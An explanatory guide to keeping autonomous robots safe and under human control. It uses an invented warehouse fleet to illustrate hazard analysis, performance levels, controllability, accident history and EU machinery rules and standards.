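# Keeping autonomous robots safe and under human control, from design to retirement

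## Autonomous robots, safety and human control: the basic ideas

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without step-by-step human instruction. Examples include warehouse vehicles that find their own way between shelves, hospital delivery carts, four-legged inspection machines and driverless cars. The first industrial robots, from the 1950s to the 1970s, replayed fixed motions with no sensory feedback, according to Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*. Their successors, up to the 2000s, could respond to input from cameras and touch sensors, but only by following if-then rules. Since the 2010s, robots have used AI to plan, learn from experience and cope with situations they weren't programmed for.

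Safety for the early machines mostly meant keeping people out of reach. An autonomous robot often has to work around people, and its makers cannot specify every movement in advance. Its safety therefore depends on people to choose its job, work out what could go wrong, set limits its software cannot override, decide who can step in and how much testing is enough, and plan how to retire it.

The calculations here use an invented example, a warehouse with a fleet of 20 identical robots. Each robot has a wheeled base and one arm for lifting boxes off shelves. It drives at up to 1.2 m/s, an ordinary walking pace. Its brakes start to act 0.2 s after a sensor detects something, and they slow the robot by 2 m/s every second (2 m/s²). The arm has an effective mass of 20 kg, which is the share of its mass that a person would feel in a collision.

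### Sensing, deciding, acting

The robot runs a loop. A laser scanner measures the distance to shelves and people. Software uses these distances to work out where the robot is and what is near it, then picks a route and a speed. Motors turn the wheels, and the movement changes what the scanner measures next. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) uses this loop to define the whole field, which it describes as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world "through continuous feedback".

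Because the loop takes time, the robot always acts on slightly outdated information. At top speed, it travels 24 cm during its 0.2 s reaction time. Errors in one step of the loop also carry over into later steps. If the software classifies a kneeling worker as a box, the route planner can work perfectly and still send the robot within a hand's breadth of the worker.

Many machines react to their surroundings without being autonomous. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), a white paper written partly by British nuclear regulators, explains the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner. An automatic cleaner follows the same path around the room every time. An adaptive one spends longer where the floor is dirtiest. An autonomous one could do either, or could decide not to clean because someone in the house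 is asleep.

Real machines mix automatic and autonomous behaviour. A warehouse robot might choose its own route and then lift every box with the same programmed motion. There are also several scales of "levels of autonomy", none of them universal, so a level number in a sales document means little unless the seller names the scale. For safety, the useful question is how much of a machine's behaviour an engineer can list beforehand, which is nearly all of it for an automatic machine but often only the limits for an autonomous one.

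### From the Ford plant to the fence, and past it

On 25 January 1979 a machine killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* calls him the first human killed by a robot. The plant stored its castings in a five-storey system in which one-ton carts with mechanical arms put parts on the racks and took them off. According to The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), the system had been giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts on its shelves, and someone asked Williams to climb up and get the parts. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), which dates the death to 26 January, says he entered the third level to investigate a malfunction. In both accounts, the carts were still running and one of them hit him.

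The family claimed that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Litton, whose division built the machine, alleged that Ford had let Williams in with the lockout off (a lockout keeps a machine from moving while someone is inside) and had not sent him to Litton's training. Both claims could be true. Because the machine could not detect people, their safety depended entirely on staying out of its way, and that day a fault in the machine gave them a reason to go in.

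Fences became the usual way to protect workers from robots. A robot arm bolted to the floor can reach only so far, so a factory can put a barrier around that space and wire the gate to cut the power when it opens. Fences work well, but people get past them. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but he hopped over it and accidentally set off the arm, which crushed him. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal off the floor, and the back end of the robot crushed him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier, but neither the training nor the rail stopped him from crossing to do a small job.

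Standards have begun to treat the defeat of safety functions as a design problem. The main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls is ISO 13849-1. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a new clause that requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function.

A fence works when the dangerous space stays in one place, but the dangerous space around the warehouse robot moves with it, at up to 1.2 m/s, through aisles where people pick stock. Fencing off the whole warehouse would keep the pickers out, and fencing in the robot would prevent it from doing its job. The robot also chooses its own route, so nobody can mark its path on the floor and tell staff to stay off it. The robot therefore has to detect people and respond to them, which makes their safety dependent on its sensors and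 software. DGUV notes that ISO 13849-1 expressly covers mobile machinery but that its content is still geared towards stationary machines.

Luckcuck and colleagues advise keeping a newly autonomous robot inside existing physical barriers at first. They would let people near it only after it has been shown that the robot cannot harm them "under any circumstance, including failures". That requirement is reasonable in a nuclear plant, where the alternative is to keep everyone out. A 20 kg arm on a moving base could never meet the requirement if it were taken literally, and warehouses work with degrees of risk instead.

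### Hazard, risk and safe states

The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine design, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (quoted in Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding*, 2022). The robot's arm is always a hazard, but the risk it presents is close to nil in an empty aisle at night and much higher at shift change. A charged battery remains a hazard even when the robot is off.

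A safety function is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk. Stopping when a person comes near is a safety function, but finding the right shelf isn't, because a mistake there only causes a delay. DGUV lists what designers have to write down for each safety function, including the event that triggers it, the reaction, the time allowed, what happens if the power fails, and the conditions for starting again. For the warehouse robot, the trigger might be a person inside a set distance and the reaction a full stop. The time allowed runs until the robot reaches its safe state, so from top speed it is 0.8 s, made up of 0.2 s to react and 0.6 s to brake.

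The safe state is the condition in which the robot presents an acceptably low risk. This often means standing still with the power off, but cutting the power can also be dangerous. If an arm with no mechanical brake is holding a box at head height, the box will drop, and a legged robot will fall over. Yang and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its software misread the situation and began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is sensible for a car with a flat tyre, so the safe state depends on what has just happened, which the robot may misjudge.

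The safety discussed so far concerns accidents, while security concerns deliberate attacks by someone who wants the robot to misbehave or wants its data. They require different methods because engineers can estimate how often relays fail from wear, whereas an attacker looks for a weak point and tries again. ISO 13849-1 leaves security to other documents. However, an attack can also cause a safety failure without breaking any hardware, for example if an intruder switches off the robot's detection of people.

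### How reliable is reliable enough

Engineers grade a safety function by its performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range for the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect people when they need it. The ranges below come from *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide by the sensor maker Keyence. The last column applies them to the warehouse's 20 robots. If each robot runs two eight-hour shifts six days a week, it works about 5,000 hours a year, and the fleet works about 100,000.

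| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One safety function across the fleet of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 failures a year |
| b | 3 in a million up to 1 in 100,000 | one every 1 to 3 years |
| c | 1 in a million up to 3 in a million | one every 3 to 10 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million up to 1 in a million | one every 10 to 100 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million up to 1 in 10 million | one every 100 to 1,000 years |

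A failure in this sense leads to an accident only if someone is in the way before anyone notices the fault. Still, the column shows that a figure that sounds negligible for one machine can matter for a fleet. At the weak end of level d, a warehouse that keeps its robots for ten years should expect about one such failure.

The level a function needs depends on the risk it has to reduce. IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' research institute, describes a procedure for setting the level based on how severe the injury would be, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. A slow arm that someone can dodge needs a lower level than a fast one in a narrow aisle.

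"Level d" rates the ability to perform a safety function "under foreseeable conditions", according to the definition IDEC quotes. This is much narrower than a statement that the robot is safe, which is how buyers sometimes read it. The hourly rate counts random hardware failures, but not faults built in from the start, such as a programming error or a badly chosen trigger distance. Designers have to guard against those by careful method, and IFA notes that software accounts for a large proportion of them. The rating leaves out even more for learned components, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than written rules. A person detector can run on flawless level d electronics and still fail to recognise somebody crouching behind a trolley, and according to DGUV, the software section of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for AI.

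### Controllability

Controllability is people's practical ability to see what a robot is doing, direct it, limit it, stop it and remove it from service. People can have one of these abilities without having the others.

- Seeing without directing: a network fault blocks outgoing commands, so the supervisor (the person who watches the fleet and can intervene) has all 20 robots on the screen and cannot send any of them anywhere.
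- Directing without seeing: the fault runs the other way, and the supervisor can order a robot to bay 12 with no idea whether someone is standing there.
- Limiting without directing: a cap in the motor electronics holds a robot to 0.5 m/s while it follows a route that nobody wanted and nobody can change.
- Stopping without removing: a worker hits the emergency stop, and the robot comes to rest across a fire exit with its wheels locked.
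- Removing without stopping: the warehouse cancels all of a robot's future jobs but has no means of interrupting the one it is on.

The word "practical" matters in the definition because people may have a way to stop a robot and still be unable to use it. Opening the fence would have stopped the robot at Urada's workplace, but Posch reports that Urada's colleagues did not know this and could only watch until someone managed to turn the power off. Luckcuck and colleagues make a related point about remote control. They want every autonomous robot to keep it as a backup in case the software fails, but the radio link then becomes part of the robot, and someone has to show that the link is safe too.

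Controllability and safety overlap, but they are not the same. A robot that ignores all commands may be harmless if it is the size of a toy, and a forklift can kill someone standing behind it even while instantly obeying every command.

### Who answers for what, and when

Three parties do most of the work of keeping a robot safe and under human control: the manufacturer that builds it, the integrator that fits it into a workplace, and the deployer that runs it there. One company may fill two or all three of these roles. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, follows the same division, with one part for manufacturers and another for integration.

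The Williams case shows that one party's failings do little to excuse another's. A jury awarded the family $10 million against Litton, which settled for less without admitting negligence and then tried to recover the money from Ford. The Court of Appeals rejected Litton's claim. It reasoned that a manufacturer has a duty not to put defective products on the market, while an employer has a different duty, to supervise and instruct the people who work with dangerous machines. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) upheld the result, even though Litton asserted that Ford had promised to train its staff and keep them out unless the lockout was on. Local law determines who pays, so the ruling is a poor guide to liability elsewhere, but its division of duties between manufacturer and employer is more widely useful.

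| Stage | Main work | Who is chiefly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the job | Setting the operating domain: the places, people, tasks and conditions that the robot must handle | Deployer, with the manufacturer or integrator |
| Design and training | Building the body, the controls, the learned components and the limits on them | Manufacturer |
| Integration | Fitting routes, racks, doors and safety functions to the site | Integrator |
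| Testing and acceptance | Trying the robot, then the whole installation, before people share the space | Manufacturer for the robot, integrator for the installation, deployer for accepting it |
| Operation | Supervising the fleet, training staff, recording incidents | Deployer |
| Maintenance and change | Repairs, software updates, new tasks | Deployer, together with whoever makes the change |
| Retirement | Taking the robot permanently out of service | Deployer, following the manufacturer's instructions |

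The stages depend on one another, and Yang and colleagues stress that an early error can spread by altering what later stages rely on. Suppose the manufacturer trains the person detector only on images of people standing and walking. The integrator, who has no reason to doubt the detector, sends the robots down an aisle with low shelves, where the deployer's pickers kneel all day. A robot fails to detect a kneeling picker and hits them, three stages after the mistake, even though each party did its own job competently.

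Retirement also affects design. Luckcuck and colleagues want the original design to describe how the robot will leave service, and they want proof that people can reach it safely, or get it out, even if the whole system has failed. The warehouse robot therefore needs a way to release its wheel brakes by hand when the battery is dead, and the manufacturer has to build this in before the first robot ships.

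## Defining the robot's task and finding its hazards

"Moves boxes around the warehouse" is a fair summary of the fleet's job, but it is little help in finding hazards because it leaves open which boxes, which parts of the warehouse and who else is there. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that a task definition list the expected inputs and outputs, the steps in order and the ways the task could fail. A mission definition then collects the tasks and adds the kinds of hazard that the site is likely to contain. One of the warehouse robot's tasks might read:

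> Drive to the shelf named in the order. Lift one closed carton of up to 8 kg from a height of 0.3 to 1.6 m, carry it to the named packing bay and set it down. If the carton is torn, stuck or missing, leave it and alert the supervisor.

The last sentence affects safety most, because a person will have to deal with every stuck carton, so people will regularly work within reach of the arm. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a University of York method for arguing that such systems are safe, describes an office delivery robot with a similar division of labour. The robot cannot load its own parcels, and its definition makes clear that a person has to load them safely.

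### The operating domain and its edges

The hard part of describing the places, people, tasks and conditions in the operating domain is choosing the level of detail. Hawkins and colleagues point out that "walls" is too coarse if some walls are glass, which a laser scanner may not detect. But every distinction multiplies the cases to analyse. Four kinds of people, five floor conditions and three light levels make 60 combinations. A first version for the warehouse might look like this.

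| Element | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Aisles 1 to 14 and the packing bays | Loading dock, lifts, glass-walled office corridor |
| People | Pickers who stand, walk or kneel; adult visitors with an escort | Children |
| Loads | Closed cartons of up to 8 kg | Open, leaking or strapped cartons |
| Lighting | At least 100 lux at floor level | Power cuts |
| Floor | Dry, level concrete | Water, oil, loose plastic wrap |
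| Misuse | Reaching past the arm, parking trolleys in the robot's lane, hanging a coat over the scanner | Sabotage, which the security analysis covers |

The robot's stopping distance depends on the floor. From top speed on dry concrete, it travels 24 cm while it reacts and 36 cm while it brakes, for a total of 60 cm. A film of water that halves its braking force would increase the total to 96 cm.

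Children may enter the building even if the task definition lists them as outside its scope. In a draft revision of ISO 12100, the international standards body ISO (2025) requires designers to consider everyone whose exposure they can reasonably foresee, including visitors and children. If the warehouse holds a family open day, it must either park the robots or have them assessed for use around children. The assessment for adults isn't enough because, as Hawkins and colleagues note, a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones.

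The domain also includes misuse, for a similar reason. ISO defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". Its examples include taking the path of least resistance and giving in to pressure to keep the machine running. A picker who is behind on orders and reaches past the robot's arm for a box is doing both.

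The robot also has to detect when it is leaving the domain, and often no sensor measures the boundary directly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that uses its wipers' rain sensor to estimate whether rainfall exceeds the maximum it can handle. The warehouse robot could use wheel slip to detect a wet floor, but only once it is already on the wet patch. Having a cleaner close the aisle on the fleet's map before mopping would be safer.

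Lighting is easier because the robot can keep a margin. It might stop work below 150 lux, although the domain extends down to 100, and resume only after the light has stayed above 150 for a minute. Without the delay, a flickering lamp could make it stop and start repeatedly.

Someone must also decide what the robot does when it is outside its intended operating conditions. Hawkins and colleagues call this a minimum risk strategy, and in many cases the best one is to return to those conditions. A robot in a power cut can't restore the light, so it might instead move slowly to the side of the aisle, clear of any fire exit, and wait for the supervisor.

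### The five steps of ISO 12100

ISO 12100 divides the rest of the work into five steps: set the machine's limits, identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, evaluate whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't. The current edition dates from 2010. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) records that a third draft of its replacement went to a twelve-week ballot on 20 July 2026, but the details here come from the second draft.

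Most of the limits come from the operating domain. ISO adds limits of space, such as the room a technician needs around the robot, and of time, such as the robot's intended lifetime and service intervals. The draft also lists limits on the use of AI, including the type of data used in training. An integrator who asked for this entry would learn that the person detector had been trained only on people standing or walking.

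To identify hazards, designers list every task people perform on the machine during its life, from transport and installation to dismantling and scrapping. ISO's minimum list includes cleaning, clearing jams, finding faults and restarting after an unplanned stop. Robert Williams, the Ford worker, died doing a job of this kind. Designers then consider the machine both when it works normally and when it malfunctions. The causes of malfunction listed in the draft range from damaged floors to "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI. Luckcuck and colleagues would also include ethical hazards. For instance, the cameras that find kneeling pickers could also record how fast each of them works.

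Designers estimate each risk from the severity of the harm and its probability. ISO breaks probability down into people's exposure, the occurrence of a hazardous event and the chance of avoiding harm. If each robot passes a kneeling picker ten times a day, the fleet makes about 62,000 such passes in a year of 312 working days. If the detector misses one kneeling picker in 100,000, it misses someone about 0.6 times a year. If five out of six of those pickers get out of the way, a robot hits someone about once every ten years. For severity, ISO asks designers to consider the worst harm that could realistically occur, which here is a head crushed against a shelf.

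All of these inputs are guesses. Woodman, Winfield and colleagues warn in *Building Safer Robots* (2012) that the probability of a hazard rapidly becomes harder to judge as the robot's surroundings become more complex. ISO advises putting resources into reducing risks rather than estimating them with absolute precision. It also cautions against treating a clean accident record as proof of low risk. For example, a warehouse that expects one such collision in ten years has about a 90% chance of having none in its first year.

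Woodman and colleagues evaluate each hazard with a grid from IEC 61508, a general standard on the safety of electronic control systems. The grid uses severity and frequency to assign the hazard's risk to one of four classes. Class I is intolerable. Class II is tolerable only if reducing the risk is impracticable or the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Class III is tolerable if further reduction would cost more than it gains, and Class IV is negligible. Any hazard in Class I or II needs a safety requirement that reduces its risk to Class III or IV.

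### Design first, warnings last

ISO requires designers to reduce risk in a fixed order. They first try to remove or reduce the hazard through design, for example with a lighter arm or a lower top speed. If that isn't enough, they add safeguards such as guards, sensors and emergency stops. Their last step is to provide information through warnings, instructions and advice on training.

The measures come in this order because a feature of the machine itself is likely to keep working, whereas ISO notes that even well-designed safeguards can fail or be defeated, and that people may not follow instructions. Design is also the only step that can remove a hazard completely.

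For the kneeling pickers, the design measure is to take the stock off the bottom shelves so that nobody has to kneel in a robot aisle. A scanner mounted low enough to detect a kneeling person is a safeguard, and it works as long as someone keeps it clean. A sign saying "Watch for robots" depends on every picker heeding it every day. A manager may still refill the empty shelves during the Christmas rush, so the log should record why they are empty.

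After adding each safety measure, designers have to check whether it has created new hazards. For example, if a measure moves stock from the bottom shelf to the top, heavy cartons can fall on people from higher up.

### Three ways of looking for hazards

ISO leaves the method of finding hazards open. Three common ones begin from different questions and so turn up different hazards.

| Method | What analysts ask | A hazard they would find | What they tend to miss |
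|---|---|---|---|
| Component failure analysis (FMEA) | How could each part fail, and what would follow? | Worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance | A detector in perfect order that fails to register a kneeling picker |
| HAZOP guide words | How could each step or message go differently from the plan? | The stop signal arrives late because the network is busy | Hazards of the task, if their diagram shows only components |
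| STPA | When would each command, or its absence, be dangerous? | The fleet software sends a robot off while a technician is working on it | Physical effects such as a spreading fire |

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, dates from the 1960s. A team takes a plan of the system and applies a list of guide words to each part of it. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) adapted five guide words from a software version of HAZOP to robots: omission, commission, early, late and value. For the step "stop for a person", the robot might fail to stop, stop when nobody is there, stop too early and block a junction, stop too late, or brake with the wrong force. For each deviation, the team records possible causes, effects, existing protection and any change it recommends.

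The hazards a team finds depend heavily on the description of the system it starts from. Woodman and colleagues cite research in which a modified HAZOP was better at finding hazards to a personal robot's users than diagrams that trace chains of failures. But they also cite the criticism that HAZOP and component failure analysis usually start from a block diagram of the system, which draws attention to failing parts and neglects hazards that arise from the robot's task. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) addresses this by applying guide words to diagrams of how people use the robot and what messages pass between them. The resulting tables of deviations are easy to fill in, but turning them into a list of hazards takes considerable expertise.

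System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with a diagram of who or what controls what. In the warehouse, the supervisor directs the fleet software, the fleet software sends jobs to each robot's controller, and the controller drives the motors. Information flows back up at every level. For each command, analysts ask whether it could be dangerous if it is missing, if it is given at all, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.

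The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) requires analysts to record five things about every unsafe command: its source, its type, the command itself, the context and the hazard it leads to. An analyst might write, "The fleet software (source) gives (type) a drive command (command) while a technician is changing a wheel (context), which can crush the technician (hazard)." The context is essential because engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. Analysts then look for what could cause the unsafe command, such as a fleet map that still shows the robot as available.

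Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA, which Leveson developed, found all the accident causes that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost, in every comparison. They have an interest in the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations without giving figures, so the claim about cost in particular needs independent support. They acknowledge some limits. An STPA diagram does not usually show physical closeness or how a fire spreads. STPA also considers the worst case without estimating how likely it is, so the team must estimate risk another way.

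For the warehouse, it makes sense to use component failure analysis on the brakes, scanner and battery, and STPA or guide words on everything that involves people, software and timing.

### Harm with nothing broken

Leveson and Thomas use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to show that part failures do not explain every accident. The spacecraft's legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not include it, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 m above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains such a loss as the result of an unsafe command based on a wrong "process model", the controller's internal record of what is happening.

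Car engineers call this problem the safety of the intended functionality, and ISO 21448 addresses it for road vehicles. The kneeling picker is a warehouse example. By the estimate above, the detector misses someone about every 19 months even when all its electronics work perfectly. Dangerous hardware failures at level d are far rarer, so more reliable hardware would hardly change the total.

Component failure analysis offers little help in finding hazards that arise without a malfunction. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), which covers control centres for ships, includes a preliminary expert comparison of hazard analysis methods. It lists existing work that applies STPA and HAZOP to such hazards, but none that applies component failure analysis.

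Hawkins and colleagues suggest going through each of the robot's decisions and comparing what is really there with what the software has registered. Suppose a person is in the robot's path. If the software has not registered them, the robot drives on and hits them. If it has, the robot could still make a bad choice, such as slowing down when it needs to stop. Stopping may be safe for that person but block an escape route. And if the software registers a person who isn't there, the robot may brake suddenly and be hit from behind.

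Stefanakos and colleagues analysed a two-armed research prototype that supports patients who cannot hold the position for a breast X-ray by themselves. They combined guide words with STPA and found that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions, and people or software misreading the state of the system. The study suggests that such hazards are common when a robot works closely with people. Because the robot is still a prototype, accident records cannot yet show which of these hazards matter most.

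### Four rows of a hazard log

A hazard log records each hazard, its risk and what people have done about it. Hawkins and colleagues recommend describing a hazardous scenario by what the robot is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. They leave out any error in the software's model of the situation because such an error is a cause, and the same scenario can have several causes.

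The log below uses the IEC 61508 grid with definitions chosen for this warehouse. "Critical" means the death or permanent disability of one person, and "marginal" means a serious injury that heals. "Probable" means about once a year across the fleet, "occasional" about once in ten years, "remote" about once in a hundred years, and "improbable" less often than that.

| Hazardous scenario | Risk before | Measures, in order | Expected risk after |
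|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal use.** The robot is driving down an aisle, a picker is kneeling in its path, and it keeps its speed. | Critical, occasional: Class II | Clear the bottom shelves; mount a scanner low enough to detect kneeling people; train pickers | Critical, remote: Class III |
| **Clearing a jam.** The arm is pulling at a stuck carton, a picker reaches in to free it, and the arm carries on as soon as the carton moves. | Marginal, probable: Class II | Shape the shelf edge so that cartons don't catch; keep the arm stopped after a jam until someone resets it from out of reach; label the arm | Marginal, remote: Class III |
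| **Maintenance.** A technician is changing a wheel, and the robot accepts a new job and drives off. | Critical, occasional: Class II | Make wheels removable from the side, so that nobody works underneath; fit a switch that cuts motor power and takes the technician's padlock; write a service procedure | Critical, improbable: Class III |
| **Retirement.** A scrap contractor cuts open a robot whose battery is still charged, and the battery catches fire. | Critical, occasional: Class II | Make the battery removable without power; cover its contacts; give the contractor instructions for discharging it | Critical, remote: Class III |

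The retirement row shows why ISO requires designers to consider every phase of the machine's life. A team could complete both a component failure analysis and an STPA of the robot in use without finding this hazard, because the battery hasn't failed and the robot gives no command.

No row ends in Class IV, because critical harm is negligible in this grid only at the lowest frequency. The deployer therefore has to record why further measures would cost more than they gain. The last column is only a prediction. A full log would name a person responsible for each measure and the test that will show whether it works.

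### Recognising a poor analysis

A reviewer can start by counting the entries in the hazard log for hazards that can arise when nothing is broken. If there are none, the team has probably listed only component failures. The reviewer can then check whether the log includes cleaners, visitors, technicians and scrap contractors, because most of the people who will come near the robot are not its operators.

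Vague entries are another warning sign. A designer can't tell what to change from "Collision with person: medium risk", because it leaves out what the robot was doing and why the person was there. Precise probabilities with no source are just as unhelpful. ISO asks designers to document the uncertainty in any data they use.

The measures column needs the closest reading. If most entries are training, signs and high-visibility vests, the team has started with the measures ISO ranks last. ISO does not accept training as a substitute for design or safeguards where these are practicable, and it requires designers to allow for the relatively low reliability of measures that depend on people. A reviewer should also ask who would want to bypass each safeguard. For example, if the arm jams ten times a shift and needs a two-minute reset each time, pickers will find a way to avoid the reset.

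Leveson and Thomas argue that a hazard should stay in the log even when a safeguard already covers it, because the safeguard may fail or prove inadequate, and the robot shouldn't be giving the unsafe command anyway. Some teams delete these hazards, which also removes the record of why the safeguard exists, so a later engineer may take the safeguard out as an unnecessary expense.

The date a hazard log was last edited can also show whether it still matches the robot. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that an analysis made at the design stage loses much of its value if the finished robot differs from the design. For example, a log last edited before the robot's arm was fitted describes the robot without the arm.

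Hawkins and colleagues recommend an independent review by a suitably qualified person, or simulations of different situations and decisions. A cheaper check is to stand in an aisle for an hour during a busy shift and write down everything people do near the robots. If a picker props a trolley against a robot or steps over its arm, the log should already have a row for it.

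## Establishing which laws and standards apply

The law determines which measures in a hazard log are compulsory, what evidence the manufacturer must keep and whether an outside body must check it. For the warehouse robots, these requirements depend on who will be near them, when they first go on sale and whether any safety function relies on a learned component.

### Laws, standards and harmonised standards

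A law binds everyone within its scope. A standard is a technical document written by a committee of specialists, and companies may ignore it unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, is voluntary, but a deployer can hold the seller to it by writing it into the purchase contract.

In the EU, some standards also have a legal effect. A harmonised standard is a European standard that supports a particular law and that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), which updates the list for machinery, states that authorities presume a machine built to such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can choose another method, but then has to show that the machine is safe enough without relying on this presumption.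 The same is true for any part of the machine that the standard doesn't cover, such as a learned person detector when the standard has nothing on learned components.

Most robot standards start at ISO. According to NSAI, Ireland's standards body, European bodies usually adopt the ISO text, harmonise it where applicable and pass it to national bodies to issue as their own. The listing for CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025) shows identical Irish, Swedish, Austrian, Danish, Polish and British versions, so a data sheet that cites three of them is citing only one standard.

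A standard may be listed long after it is published. ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, but the Commission did not list it until 7 September 2026. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, some people took the delay as a sign that the standard had failed its assessment, while a manager at the European standards body CEN attributed it to a lawsuit by ISO and the IEC. For those 19 months, the legal presumption applied only to robots built to the 2011 edition.

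The new listing will last only 135 days because it falls under the 2006 Machinery Directive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027, and the old list of standards lapses the same day. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe a review of about 670 standards for a new list, with restrictions on those that don't fully meet new requirements, such as the ones on AI. IBF Solutions expects the first new list before the end of 2026. Anyone selling a robot in February 2027 will need to check that ISO 10218 is on the new list and read any restrictions attached to it.

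A standard can also conflict with the law it is meant to support. At the same meeting, France argued that the draft revision of ISO 12100 is incompatible with the Machinery Regulation. The draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, whereas France reads the Regulation as requiring physical barriers. The group broadly agreed that the draft needed to be aligned with the Regulation. Otherwise, a manufacturer of any robot that works without a fence could follow the standard and still break the law.

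### Why use matters more than shape

The Machinery Regulation covers almost any assembly with a motor and a moving part built for a specific application. Some exclusions depend on purpose, so the regulation can cover a four-legged robot designed to inspect refineries but exclude one with the same legs and motors designed specially for the police. It also excludes driverless cars, because the EU approves road vehicles under separate laws.

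Standards divide robots by use even more finely. The table shows which standards apply to one design, a wheeled base with an arm, when only its job changes.

| Job | Effect on the rules in the EU |
|---|---|
| Moving cartons among warehouse staff | Machinery Regulation, with ISO 10218 for the arm and its application |
| Fetching goods for customers in a shop | Machinery Regulation, but public access puts the robot outside ISO 10218-1 |
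| Feeding cattle | Machinery Regulation, with a separate standard for robotic feed systems, ISO 3991 |
| Temporary laboratory research, if specially designed for it | Outside the Machinery Regulation |
| Police work, if specially designed for it | Outside the Machinery Regulation |

ISO 10218-1 can cover some uses of a robot in a building but not others. It excludes uses in which "the public, all ages or non-working adults have access", and the warehouse's operating domain includes adult visitors with an escort. A visiting engineer from a supplier is at work, but a retired employee on a tour isn't, so the standard doesn't cover robots operating where the retiree has access. The simplest solution is to park the robots during tours and write that into the operating domain. Otherwise the manufacturer needs another basis for showing that the robots are safe around such visitors.

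### What changes in the EU on 20 January 2027

The EU's machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to its consolidated text. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary written when the law was passed, gives 14 January 2027, but a later correction changed the date.

Which law applies to a machine depends on when that machine is first supplied on the EU market. If the warehouse's supplier delivers 12 newly built robots in December 2026 and eight more in February 2027, the old Directive covers the first 12 and the new Regulation covers the other eight, even if all 20 are identical. The deployer will then have two sets of documents for one fleet and should record which set applies to each robot.

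The Regulation places most of its duties on the manufacturer, who must assess the risks, meet the essential health and safety requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. An integrator or deployer can also become a manufacturer, because machines "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole" count as one machine. Twenty robots that share fleet software with conveyors and automatic doors may well meet that description. Whoever combines them would then have to assess the hazards of the combination, such as a door closing on a robot that has stopped for a picker. A company that builds such a system for its own use also counts as its manufacturer.

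For machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with some autonomy, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in foreseeable ways. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate what it is about to do, and why, in a way operators can understand.

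The control system has to record data on safety-related decisions for safety functions that rely on software, and keep the data for a year. If a warehouse robot hits a kneeling picker, the data could show whether the detector registered anyone. But the Regulation requires them only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. It gives the picker and the deployer no right to see them, so a deployer who wants the data after an accident should secure access in the purchase contract.

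### When an outside body has to check

Manufacturers of most machines may assess their own products. For some categories, the Machinery Regulation requires an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to do this.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A safety component, or a system built into a machine, that uses machine learning, has self-evolving behaviour and performs a safety function | Always a notified body |
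| Certain other products, including devices for detecting people and logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| Machines in neither list | The manufacturer |

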